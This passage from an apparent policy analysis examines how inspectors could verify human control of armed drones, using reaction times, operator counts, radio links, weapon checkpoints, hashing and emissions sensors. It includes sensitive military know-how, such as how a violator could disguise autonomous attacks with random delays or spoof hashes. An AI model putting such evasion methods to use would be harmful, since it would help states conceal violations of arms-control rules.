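Delays can be long even when a drone is close to its controller. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured delays of 174.5 ms for video and about 26 ms for commands with a small DJI Tello drone hovering ten metres from its controller. These delays would bring the total to about 420 ms.

A computer on the drone needs neither link. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that takes 40 ms to turn a sensor reading into a command. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and left the starting podium an average of 120 ms before them.

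The totals in the table cover steering only. An attack also requires a decision, and there seems to be no public measurement of how long a drone pilot takes to make one. If the pilot needs two seconds to judge whether the figure beside a truck is a soldier, the total on the commercial network rises to about 2.3 seconds. Altmann thinks human deliberation might take minutes. The gap between human and machine reaction times is therefore likely to be much wider for choosing a target than for steering.

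### Timing a reaction from the ground

Even the narrower gap, between 40 ms and 300 ms, is measurable, since it spans about eight frames of ordinary video, or 5 metres of flight at 20 metres a second. It is harder to tell when to start timing, because an observer on the ground may see a truck leave a wood without knowing when the drone's camera could first see it. The drone also needs time to tilt and change course, whether a person or software is steering.

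Anticipation can make a person's reactions look faster than they are. The pilots in Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's experiment first looked at a gate about 1.5 seconds before they reached it, so they were often preparing a turn well before it began. A military pilot who expects a truck to come out of the woods can prepare in the same way. Repeated observations help rule out lucky guesses. If a lucky guess produced a suspiciously fast reaction once in 20 cases, five in a row would happen by luck about once in three million, although a shared technical cause could also produce all five.

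Automatic guidance is the most likely shared cause. A drone following a truck that its pilot has marked will swerve at machine speed when the truck swerves. Nearly all small drones also correct for gusts automatically, and many avoid obstacles. Fast steering is therefore weak evidence of an autonomous attack. A quick switch between targets is better evidence, such as when a drone abandons one truck and attacks another within a fraction of a second after the second truck appears.

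Defenders are unusually well placed to test whether a drone chooses its own targets because they control some of what it sees. They could uncover a decoy at a moment they choose and time the drone's response. If they also run the jammer, they know roughly when the drone lost its link. A drone that keeps heading towards the same truck after that may just be finishing an attack that a person ordered. If it turns towards a decoy that appeared only after the link went down, it has probably chosen a target itself, provided that the jamming worked and the drone had no other link. This test seems to measure target selection more directly than timing how quickly the drone steers, but the defender is a party to the conflict, and others may not believe its account.

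A violator can evade reaction-time checks by adding a delay. Software that waits a random two to four seconds before attacking will look human. The wait makes almost no difference against a parked truck, but it matters more in a fast fight. Thirtyacre put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft, and scored their final positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind). In high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4. A violator trying to avoid detection might therefore give up some of the advantage of machine speed, or use that speed only where it matters most, such as in close defence of ships and bases, which most proposals exempt.

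### How many drones one person can direct

The second indicator requires an estimate of how many drones an operator can handle. Researchers on human-robot interaction call this number the fan-out, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, were early advocates of measuring it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

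vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to correct it. Suppose a drone can fly for 50 seconds unattended and then needs 10 seconds of attention. During those 50 seconds the operator can attend to five other drones, so one operator can handle six. An attack by 120 such drones would need 20 operators.

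Real operators do worse than this. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, break interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that vehicles spend waiting while the operator is busy or has not noticed a problem. If that wait is 15 seconds, each operator can handle 50 / (10 + 15) + 1 = 3 drones, and the attack needs 40 people. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, in which one person supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle.

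These errors are on the safe side for an inspector, because a formula that overstates how many drones one operator can control will understate how many operators a lawful attack needs. A bigger problem is that inspectors cannot observe neglect time from outside, and it depends on automation that no proposed rule forbids. If better navigation software lets each drone fly unattended for ten minutes, the same formula gives 61 drones per operator, and two people could manage all 120.

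The time a person needs to approve an attack gives a second and more useful bound on the number of operators, because better navigation does not shorten it. Suppose a swarm makes 30 separate attacks in 60 seconds, and a person needs 10 seconds to examine and approve each one. Approving them all takes 300 seconds of work in one minute, so at least five people must share it. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and staying within that limit would require eight people.

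This result depends heavily on the time allowed for each approval. At two seconds each, one person could approve all 30 attacks, while at 30 seconds each it would take 15 people. The bound would work as a test if a treaty required a minimum time for each decision, but without that minimum the accused state can say that its operators are quick. The bound also fails if people approved the targets the day before. It works best for targets that nobody could have known about in advance, such as vehicles that arrived during the attack.

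### One commander with a hundred robots

The best evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a study of its final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on the Fort Campbell army base. One person in a virtual-reality headset directed small aircraft and ground robots that searched buildings and dealt with printed markers representing hostile people, bombs and civilians. On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

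Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates indicated overload, and they conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100. That is probably right for people like the study's two commanders, who had both helped develop the system. But the researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used a model to estimate the visual workload, which must have been considerable. They also have no workload data for the largest session, in which both commanders worked together with 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles. Throughout the study, other staff changed batteries and watched for accidents.

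At 10 seconds of attention per vehicle, the formula allows one person to control 100 vehicles only if each can operate unattended for 990 seconds, or about 16 minutes. The aircraft's batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so a commander directing them individually could have attended to each one roughly once per flight. The commanders instead gave orders to groups. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles nearby and send them. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. A Raytheon BBN engineer quoted in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* said the operator deals with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals".

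The experiment therefore shows that an observer can't infer AI control simply from the number of drones. This makes Altmann's version of the indicator more sensible, because it counts independent sub-swarms. If 120 drones move as 12 groups of ten, and each group needs as much attention as one drone in the earlier example, two operators are enough. To count the groups, the observer has to work out from the tracks which drones belong together, but a single group can split up according to a plan made before launch.

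When a vehicle's camera recognised a marker in OFFSET, the software looked up what the marker stood for and triggered any necessary response. If the markers had been real people and the responses real attacks, a commander who had ordered a search of the area would not necessarily have selected any of them. OFFSET therefore did not show that one person can choose a hundred targets. One order can direct a hundred vehicles because it leaves most of the choices to software. Under a total ban, the order's lawfulness would depend on whether those choices included selecting targets.

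### Mass attacks since 2025

Russia's raids on Ukrainian cities show that the number of drones in an attack is, by itself, little evidence of AI control. On one night in September 2025, according to Ukraine's air force, Russia launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys. At six drones per operator, they would have needed more than 130 operators. But most drones of this type fly to coordinates someone entered before launch and need no operator in flight.

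Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 might have misled an observer in a different way. Small drones flew out of trucks parked near several airfields thousands of kilometres apart, with no sign of a large crew nearby. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, so an observer could have underestimated the number of operators by a factor of a hundred. Ukraine's security service said that software could take over and follow a planned route if a drone lost its signal. The targets were mostly parked aircraft, which planners could have picked out beforehand on satellite images.

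Smaller groups of drones may be a better guide to where AI is used. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer, usually with three drones at a time. The software let the drones decide among themselves when each would strike. An officer said three people could run an operation that would otherwise need nine. The number of drones alone would have given an observer no reason to suspect that AI was coordinating them.

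Counting operators requires some access to the attacker's side. A treaty could require states to declare their control stations, or inspectors could try to locate operators from outside. *Can the Operator of a Drone Be Located* (2020) trained a neural network to predict an operator's position from the drone's path alone, with 73% accuracy, but only in a simulator. This method would be of little use against operators in another country.

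### Recognising a pilot by the flying

People may also fly less consistently than software. Swift's lap times varied less than those of the human champions, who decided lap by lap how hard to push. The piloted racing flights collected in *Race Against the Machine* (2023) also varied more than the autonomous ones. However, those autonomous drones received their position 275 times a second from an external camera system, which they would not have over a battlefield.

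Individual pilots have recognisable habits. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, describes a system by Shoufan and colleagues that identified which of 20 pilots was flying. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The system needs earlier recordings of every pilot and works only when the pilot is steering directly. An army is unlikely to hand over such recordings, and a flight that matches none of them may have a new pilot.

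No one seems to have published a test of a classifier that sorts real flights into human-piloted and autonomous ones, let alone military flights under jamming. Even a good classifier would detect only whether a person was steering, which is different from whether a person chose the target. If a person clicks on a truck and leaves the flying to an autopilot, the track would look machine-like even though the attack is lawful. A violator could also train software on recordings of human pilots so that it reproduces their hesitations.

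### Radio links and radio silence

Radio signals can show whether a drone's movements depend on commands from elsewhere. *PiNcH* (2019) found that about 1.5 seconds of network traffic was enough to tell which of seven stick movements somebody was making, with a success rate above 95%. The researchers had removed the propellers, so the drone was not flying. If the method also works in the field, an observer could check whether commands on the link match the drone's turns. A close match until impact would be good evidence that something on the ground was steering.

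A drone's live link, like a receiver found in wreckage, could connect it to a computer rather than a person. In *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025), a ground computer received a drone's video over Wi-Fi, recognised hand gestures in it and sent back commands. This took about 150 ms, less than the 220 ms a pilot needs to react to what they see. A drone with a live link can therefore still react faster than a person could, so it is worth checking the link and the reaction times together. Repeated reactions within 150 ms to events that nobody could have anticipated would point to software, either on the drone or at the other end of the link.

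Radio silence is imperfect evidence of AI control because pre-programmed routes, optical fibres and jamming can also produce it when a person has chosen the target. Suppose that 70% of AI-controlled drones and 10% of human-controlled ones attack in radio silence, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7. If armies respond to jamming by switching to fibre until half of their human-controlled drones are silent, the ratio falls to 1.4, even if the number of autonomous attacks stays the same.

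### Innocent under which rule?

Several of these alternative explanations are innocent only under some of the three example rules.

| What really happened | Total ban | Anti-personnel ban | Human-control duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones follow pre-programmed routes to coordinates a person chose | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if the information is still good |
| One order sends many drones to targets a person chose | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
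| One order sends many drones to find and attack vehicles | Illicit | Lawful | Depends on the area and time |
| One order sends many drones to find and attack people | Illicit | Illicit | Depends on the setting |
| Automatic guidance follows a target the pilot marked | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
| A pilot selects and attacks a target through an optical fibre | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
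| After jamming, a drone finishes an attack on a marked target | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
| After jamming, a drone looks for another vehicle to attack | Illicit | Lawful | Depends on the limits set before launch |

The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart. Forty drones that attack forty trucks in a valley may look the same whether an officer marked every truck on a drone image that morning or told the swarm to destroy any truck it found. An observer might see the difference if one truck drove off before the attack and another arrived, since drones with a fixed list should not attack the new one. If nothing in the valley changed, the drones' flight tracks could be identical, and the observer would need to see the order given to the drones.

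## Inspecting the parts of a drone that control its weapon

Wreckage and flight tracks usually don't reveal the order that sent a drone to attack. With the owner's consent, inspectors could open a working drone before any attack and find out which parts can make its weapon fire. Many modern drones would fail this capability check even if their owners complied with the rule. But a state could build drones that cannot fire without an outside command, and inspectors could try to confirm that they work that way. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how such an inspection might work, as a starting point for engineers rather than a finished method. There seems to be no public record of anyone trying it on a military drone.

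### Do inspectors need all the software?

The usual objection is that inspectors would have to examine a weapon's software and no state would let them. Gubrud (2014) described this as a common remark at the UN talks in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*. He added that even well-documented software can be very difficult to read, and that an owner may deliberately obscure it. He proposed checking human control of each attack instead. Altmann, who had worked with him on that idea, repeated the objection in Lawfare ten years later, saying that armed forces would find software inspection "much too intrusive".

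Mittelsteadt thinks the objection rests on treating a weapon as a single block. On that view, any unread part might contain a program that can fire the weapon, so inspectors have to read everything. Suppose a drone has a million lines of code and an inspector reads 200 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Even then, the inspector would not know what the drone's neural networks might do, because their behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for interpreting such networks are still too immature to give evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

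A drone's subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and firing, often run their own software. If a rule reserves the use of force for people, inspectors can accept AI in the drone as long as it cannot control the subsystem that fires. They may therefore need to see only a small part of the software. Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone, where Apple would presumably be more willing to show inspectors the flashlight app's code than the whole operating system's.

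### Open zones, closed zones and checkpoints

Mittelsteadt divides the drone into two kinds of zone. A verification zone is a subsystem that the owner opens to inspectors, who can examine its code or hardware and see where its instructions come from. A quarantine zone stays closed, and inspectors presume that it contains AI, whether or not it does. The owner can therefore keep the closed parts secret without having to prove anything about them. The presumption will often be correct, since *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that AI systems for real-time targeting or coordination are already in use in the air, on land and at sea.

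A checkpoint is an interface that controls what may pass into a verification zone, accepting certain commands from certain senders and blocking the rest. Mittelsteadt expects its code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. An inspector reading 200 lines an hour would need ten hours to read a checkpoint of 2,000 lines.

States would have to agree beforehand which subsystems to open to inspection, and then keep their most secret technology out of them. Mittelsteadt also suggests standard labels, physical markings and clear comments in the code. Choosing the subsystems would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation. Inspecting only the latch that holds a missile would reveal almost nothing about what can open the latch, but including the targeting system would expose what the owner most wants to hide.

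### Following the commands into a drone

Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The owner opens the weapon-release subsystem to inspection and keeps irrelevant subsystems, such as fuel management, closed. The inspector first checks whether the weapon-release subsystem contains AI, then traces each of its inputs back to a source. If instructions can come from a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot rule out AI control. If they can come only from an open zone without AI, the inspector can conclude that AI does not control the use of force.

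Suppose the drone carries two small missiles, and the inspector finds four connections into the weapon-release subsystem.

| Connection | Where it leads | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fire command | Radio receiver, open to inspection | The command comes from outside the drone |
| Target coordinates | Navigation computer, closed | An AI may determine where the missile goes |
| Electrical power | Battery controller, closed | An AI could prevent a launch, but not cause one if the circuit is sound |
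| Maintenance socket | Nothing during flight | No AI control if the socket is dead in flight |

The inspector has to check every connection, because one that carries a fire command from a closed part is enough to allow AI control. Shared cables often make this difficult. If the radio and the navigation computer send messages to the weapon along the same cable, either could send the command to fire, so the checkpoint needs a way to recognise the sender. The operator's console could sign each command with a secret key, and the checkpoint could reject any command without a valid signature. The radio equipment in between could then stay closed, but inspectors would need evidence that no closed part of the drone held a copy of the key.

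### When an AI may send coordinates

Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which gives different sources different degrees of control. A navigation AI could send target coordinates to the weapon, but the checkpoint would block any order to fire from that AI. The inspector could then conclude that no AI on board can start an attack, but could not conclude that a person decides what the weapon hits.

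Selecting a target is usually a critical function too. Suppose an operator sees a truck on the screen and orders a strike, but the navigation computer sends the missile the coordinates of a bus 300 metres away. The machine has then selected the target, even though a person ordered the attack. To prevent this, the operator's signed order could include the truck's coordinates, and the checkpoint could block the launch if the navigation computer's coordinates were more than, say, 20 metres from them. This comparison needs little code, but moving targets would complicate it. A truck travelling at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres in two seconds, so the operator would have to keep updating the order or accept a wider limit.

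The centaur checkpoint is a poor fit for one-way attack drones such as the Kargu-2 and the V2U, which have no separate weapon to release. Once the charge is armed, an AI that is allowed to steer the drone can attack without permission to fire. Inspectors could look for a design in which a person has to arm the charge shortly before impact. Otherwise they would have to include the guidance system in the verification zone, which is probably the part the owner least wants to show. Given how many of these drones Russia and Ukraine use, this seems a serious gap in the proposal.

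How useful a checkpoint is also depends on the rule it enforces. Under an anti-personnel ban, it would have to let an AI fire only at vehicles, but it would rely on recognition software in a closed zone to label a target as a vehicle. A human-control duty is easier to build into a checkpoint if the duty limits the area, duration or number of attacks. The checkpoint could compare the drone's position, a clock and an attack counter with limits set before launch, as long as the AI could not alter them.

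### Checking the wiring

The strongest way to separate a weapon from a computer that may contain AI is an air gap, which means that no wire or radio link connects the two, so the AI cannot send the weapon a command. To confirm an air gap, an inspector could follow the cables, look for radio parts on the circuit boards and test whether current flows between points that should be separate.

Such tests are closer to traditional arms control than reading code is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that states have relied on physical measurements that experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI systems lack an equivalent. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argue that hardware is easier to govern than code because people can count, track and inspect it, while code is very easy to copy.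 But they call their discussion exploratory and expect major practical difficulties.

Mittelsteadt proposes a hardware inspection for states that refuse to show any software. The inspector checks that the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and that nothing connects it to an AI elsewhere. As with wreckage, the absence of a chip does not rule out AI control, so checking the wiring matters more than looking for a chip. Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and would use it mainly to decide which systems need closer scrutiny. He assumes that inspectors would learn few secrets from the chips, though he concedes he may have missed some risks. His caution seems justified, since Ukrainian investigators learned a good deal about the V2U's suppliers and capabilities from its parts.

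A complete air gap is rarely practical, because a guided missile needs information about its target and may share a power supply with the rest of the drone. Designers would often have to rely on software to keep the zones apart, and Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system closed to inspectors. But an operating system normally controls the memory of every program that runs under it, so it could bypass or alter a checkpoint on the same processor. An inspector could therefore read all of the checkpoint's code and still not know whether it worked, a problem Mittelsteadt does not fully resolve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) holds that reliable digital verification typically requires looking at "the whole stack", meaning the hardware and every layer of software on it.

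One solution is to give the checkpoint its own small processor, with all of its software open. Another is to run the closed programs on top of an open system that keeps them apart. The best-known candidate is seL4, an open-source operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines, with mathematical proofs that it enforces this separation on certain processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists it among the projects that could help rival states agree on a trusted design. Engineers in a DARPA programme during the 2010s put seL4 on a Boeing helicopter that could fly without a pilot. Hackers who started with full control of one non-critical part of its mission computer could not break into the rest. The test showed that software separation can work on a real aircraft, but the helicopter's builders wanted it to work, and an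 inspector could not assume the same of a state under suspicion.

### Who or what is at the console

Tracing a fire command to a console does not prove that a person gave it, because the console is also a computer and a program running on it could send the same command. Inspectors would have to treat the console as another verification zone and trace the command back to something physical, such as a trigger that closes an electrical circuit. If software could not imitate the trigger, they would have good evidence that somebody or something had to press it. They still would not know who or what pressed it in a later attack, or how carefully any person involved had considered the decision.

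Harack and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a similar proposal, in which a state reveals enough of a weapon's hardware design to show that an onboard AI cannot fire it. A remote automated system could still send the signal to fire. But they point out that the weapon would then depend on its connection to that system, which would limit its range and autonomy.

Establishing that every attack needs a command from outside the drone may be the inspection's most useful result. With that limit, a fleet that switched to AI control at the start of an offensive would need thousands of working links, which the defender could try to jam. This would make such a switch harder, even if nobody could prove that people were sending the commands. The inspection would help less with drones controlled through optical fibres, although the fibre limits how far they can fly.

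An AI can also influence an attack without sending any command to the weapon. The operator's picture normally passes through the camera, the video processor and perhaps recognition software, all of which may be in closed zones. The software might label a truck as a tank, leave out the bus beside it or show only one of several possible targets. The operator would then give a genuine order, but the software would largely have chosen the target. Mittelsteadt's inspector traces commands into the weapon, not information out to the operator, so he would miss this.

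States could reduce the problem by requiring the console to show the original video next to the processed version, with inspectors checking both paths, though the AI might still decide where the camera points. Inspectors could also watch a trial in which the software mislabels some of the targets, to see how often operators notice. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a related requirement that the US Defense Department already has, that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and be tested realistically before they enter service. A state could invite inspectors to these tests, but good results would not show how operators behave in a war.

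### Can current weapons be divided this way?

Mittelsteadt thinks his proposal would be hard to apply to current designs. Many systems are partly modular, but their parts are so interconnected that engineers may not be able to separate the relevant ones.

Some existing weapons connect to aircraft through MIL-STD-1760, a US standard from the 1980s that provides a data connection for messages and a separate wire for "release consent". The weapon is not supposed to act on safety-critical commands unless this wire carries a signal. An inspector could trace the wire fairly easily. In a crewed aircraft, it may lead back to a cockpit switch, but in a drone a computer has to turn a radio message into the signal, so inspectors would need to examine that computer too.

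Small drones often have one board for the autopilot and another for recognising objects, with a visible cable between them. The recognition computer may steer the drone through this cable, and in a one-way attack drone, steering can amount to control of the weapon, so the cable may be a less convenient place for a checkpoint than it looks. Other designs run navigation, recognition and communications on a single computer, so separating them physically would require at least one more processor. The chip might cost only a few dollars, and most of the expense would probably come from redesigning and retesting the drone.

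Open architectures could help inspectors by providing standard connections and clear documentation. In these designs, the connections between parts are published so that an armed force can replace a radio or sensor without going back to the original manufacturer. US law has required major weapons programmes approved since 2019 to use a modular open approach as far as practicable. But open architectures are meant to make parts easy to connect, while a verification zone depends on keeping some parts apart. A drone can have replaceable modules and still let all of them send messages to the weapon.

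### The price of a drone that needs permission

Mittelsteadt concedes that his proposal would require substantial redesign, which he expects states to introduce gradually as they develop new weapons. He compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States joined in 1997 and did not finish destroying its declared stockpile until 2023. The comparison shows that states will sometimes carry out slow and expensive treaty obligations. But the United States was disposing of weapons it no longer wanted, which is easier to accept than adding restrictions to weapons it relies on.

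He also warns that sending every instruction through a checkpoint may slow the system down. The delay should hardly matter for a fire command, because checking a digital signature takes perhaps a few milliseconds on a modest processor, far less than a pilot's reaction time. It would be more serious if all the sensor data had to pass through the same checkpoint, so designers would have to limit the checkpoint to important commands.

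Cyber risk is a greater concern, because an enemy who learns how the checkpoint works could try to block it or forge commands. A well-designed signature system stays secure even if everyone can read its code, as long as the keys remain secret. But Harack and colleagues observe that nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary counter it. The inspection's main finding, that a drone cannot attack without a radio command, would also show an enemy that jamming the command will stop the attack. An army that bought autonomous drones to withstand jamming would be giving up the feature it most wanted.

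Mistrust would make even limited access hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. States have, however, accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear sites, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes. The paper still describes inspections as a weak option for military AI as long as owners can quickly change the software after the inspectors leave.

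Inspectors would also need to know that the drone they examined was typical. Harack and colleagues say that a demonstration would have to be repeated in some way for all devices of a class. Random sampling could reduce the work. If 5% of a large fleet had different wiring, inspecting 60 drones chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. The sample would have to come from the whole fleet, including any drones the owner had not declared.

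Harack and colleagues conclude that using hardware to limit an AI's control appears technically possible, but that states may not tolerate the inspections. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They see some hope in methods that would confirm a design without revealing it, similar to those physicists have proposed for nuclear warheads, but such methods remain speculative for drones.

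Aarne and Petrie suggest building the check into the AI chip. An added security processor could provide evidence about how the drone is configured, for example that it requires a human in the loop, or could enforce that requirement directly. Rival states could design overlapping parts of such a system so that neither had to trust the other's work. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to turn a treaty commitment into a rule that a chip can check, and how other states could confirm that the chip was correctly installed without learning too much about the rest of the drone. The second question is much the same secrecy problem that Mittelsteadt set out to solve.

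## Detecting changes after an inspection

An inspection shows how a drone is configured on the day inspectors open it, but the owner can install different software that evening. Mittelsteadt proposes three ways to detect such a change. Inspectors could store a hash of the approved code, keep a scrambled but working copy of it, or attach a sensor that learns the radio emissions of the approved software and reports anything unfamiliar. None of these would stop an owner from changing the software, but they would make a secret change riskier.

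### Hashes and scrambled copies

At the end of an inspection, the inspector computes and keeps a hash of the drone's code, then hashes the code again on a later visit to see whether it has changed. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result, although the broadcasts would help an enemy find the drone.

If the drone's own computer computes the hash, altered software can return the hash of the original software. The inspector therefore needs to read the memory directly, using equipment that both sides trust, and to check that the drone has no second memory holding another program.

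The inspector also has to decide what to hash. A neural network's learned numbers and a program's settings are data, so a hash of the program alone would miss a network retrained to recognise people, or a changed setting that lets the drone attack without waiting for an order. Hashing the whole drive would cover both, but the hash would change whenever somebody loaded a new map. The best compromise is probably to hash only the checkpoint that controls the weapon, along with its settings. Mittelsteadt allows for this when he suggests hashing just a verification zone.

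A cheat might alter the code without altering its hash. Mittelsteadt considers this extremely unlikely with the best hash functions, but he notes that reputable organisations have backed functions that later turned out to be vulnerable. Inspectors could store two hashes from different functions at the outset, since they will not have the original code to compute a new hash if one function proves vulnerable.

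Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people cannot understand it but it still runs as before. Inspectors could keep the scrambled code and compare it with the drone's code on the next visit to see how much had changed, which a hash cannot show. But Mittelsteadt reports that, by DARPA's assessment at the time, the best obfuscation took only about a day to crack. Even without understanding the code, a rival could run it on pictures of its own vehicles to look for camouflage that the drone's network misses. Mittelsteadt thinks obfuscation is probably less secure than hashing, and it is hard to see why a state would choose it.

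### How an emissions sensor works

An emissions sensor could check for software changes between inspections without reading any code. At each tick of a processor's clock, its circuits draw a current that depends on the instructions they are carrying out. This produces a weak radio signal at the clock frequency, which Mittelsteadt calls Van Eck radiation, whose strength varies with the program's activity. With the owner's consent, inspectors would fit a sensor near the drone's computer, record the emissions of the approved software, and have the sensor report any pattern missing from the recording. He expects the signal to be too garbled to reveal the drone's algorithms but consistent enough to show when the software has changed.

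He relies on *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), DARPA-funded research mainly from Georgia Tech that, by his account, detected injected malware more than 99% of the time. He thinks the same process could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". *IDEA* cuts the recorded signal into overlapping pieces, each about 5 microseconds long on one of the boards, and stores the distinct ones in a dictionary. During monitoring, it finds the closest dictionary entry for each new piece and measures the difference. It raises an alarm if the average difference over a short period exceeds a threshold.

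| Device | What it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altera DE-1, a board with a programmable chip | Three small benchmark programs | All attacks detected; false alarms under 1%, but up to 12% for code changes in one program |
| Arduino Uno, a simple hobbyist board | Syringe pump, soldering-iron controller and robotic arm | All 75 altered runs detected; no false alarms in 75 normal runs |
| A13-OLinuXino, a small Linux computer | One benchmark program, with pieces of another program's signal inserted | Reliable for insertions of at least 800 instructions |

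The 99% figure therefore applies to small devices in a laboratory, each running one small program. The researchers placed an antenna 1 to 3 metres from the Altera board, and the results were slightly worse at 3 metres. They used a magnetic probe close to the Arduino.

The type of attack matters too. Of the 424 infected runs on the Altera board, 402 contained ransomware or code for flooding a network with traffic, which are unlike anything the programs normally do. Only 22 contained a change to the program's own code, the attack closest to what a cheating owner would do. The program with the 12% false-alarm rate had nine such runs.

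Khan and colleagues also added artificial noise to the signal from one program and measured how often their system rated an infected run as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The system did so 99.6% of the time when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, 95% when it was ten times as strong, and 67% when it was about three times as strong.

The researchers acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to large programs, because the dictionary has to cover nearly everything the program normally does. They point out that 20 nested yes-or-no decisions allow over a million paths. A drone's software must have far more paths, and the first lawful use of a rare one could set off a false alarm.

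### Larger processors and neural networks

A modern drone computer has several processor cores running different programs at once. In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (2026), a study funded by South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, Bae, Park and colleagues monitored the four cores of a Raspberry Pi 4B separately. One core ran a small neural network, while the others did encryption, image processing and arithmetic. When they started an unfamiliar program on any core, their system could distinguish it from normal activity almost perfectly. They suggest using the method to inspect missiles and drones, but they tested only one unfamiliar program, an ordinary file-search command. The method also required opening the case, placing a fine probe exactly for each core, and keeping the clock speed fixed. They propose that designers build measurement ports into future equipment, so states would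 have to agree on this before building the drones.

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses a chip's power consumption to detect changes within the neural network it is running. Paul and Zuzak ran four small networks on a microcontroller and altered them in three ways, including retraining them on misleading data. Across 1,600 tests, the method detected every altered network and raised no false alarms, using power measurements from only five runs of the network. It needed a trusted recording of the original network, and the chip ran nothing else during the tests.

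Power or electromagnetic measurements can show that somebody has retrained a network, but they are much worse at showing what it now looks for. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies used these measurements to identify a network's layer types and overall structure. Recovering all its learned numbers exactly, under realistic conditions, remains an open problem. A network retrained to find people instead of trucks could keep the same structure, so an inspector enforcing an anti-personnel ban would learn only that the network had changed.

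An owner might still fear that the sensor could be used to steal the network. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that extracted learned numbers from a network on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, an older relative of the V2U's computer. The attack took about 15 million measurements over ten days, and the attackers had to know the network's structure and choose its inputs. In simulations with realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than ten million measurements for the first layer alone. But they also found that an approximate copy takes far fewer measurements than an exact one, and an approximate copy may be enough for designing camouflage. Since a treaty sensor could stay on a drone for years, the owner would probably insist that it report only whether the emissions match.

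### One altered drone among a thousand

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 drones, one of which has altered software. Their sensor detects 99% of altered drones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. On average, the inspection produces 0.99 true alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are true. The share is this low, even though the sensor is good (its likelihood ratio is 99), because altered drones are so rare.

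A second check of the flagged drones would remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first check's. On average, 0.98 true alarms and 0.10 false ones would remain, so about 91% of those alarms would be true. The chance of missing the altered drone would rise from 1% to 2%. But some false alarms have lasting causes, such as a worn part. If half of the false alarms do, about five would recur, and only 16% of the remaining alarms would be true.

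It would be better to follow the sensor with a different kind of check, such as comparing hashes of the code. Worn parts do not change the code, so this would clear nearly all of the wrongly flagged drones, and inspectors would have to open 11 drones instead of 1,000. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Defense Department, similarly proposes using power measurements of microcontrollers to decide which chips to send for laboratory forensics, which take days or weeks per device.

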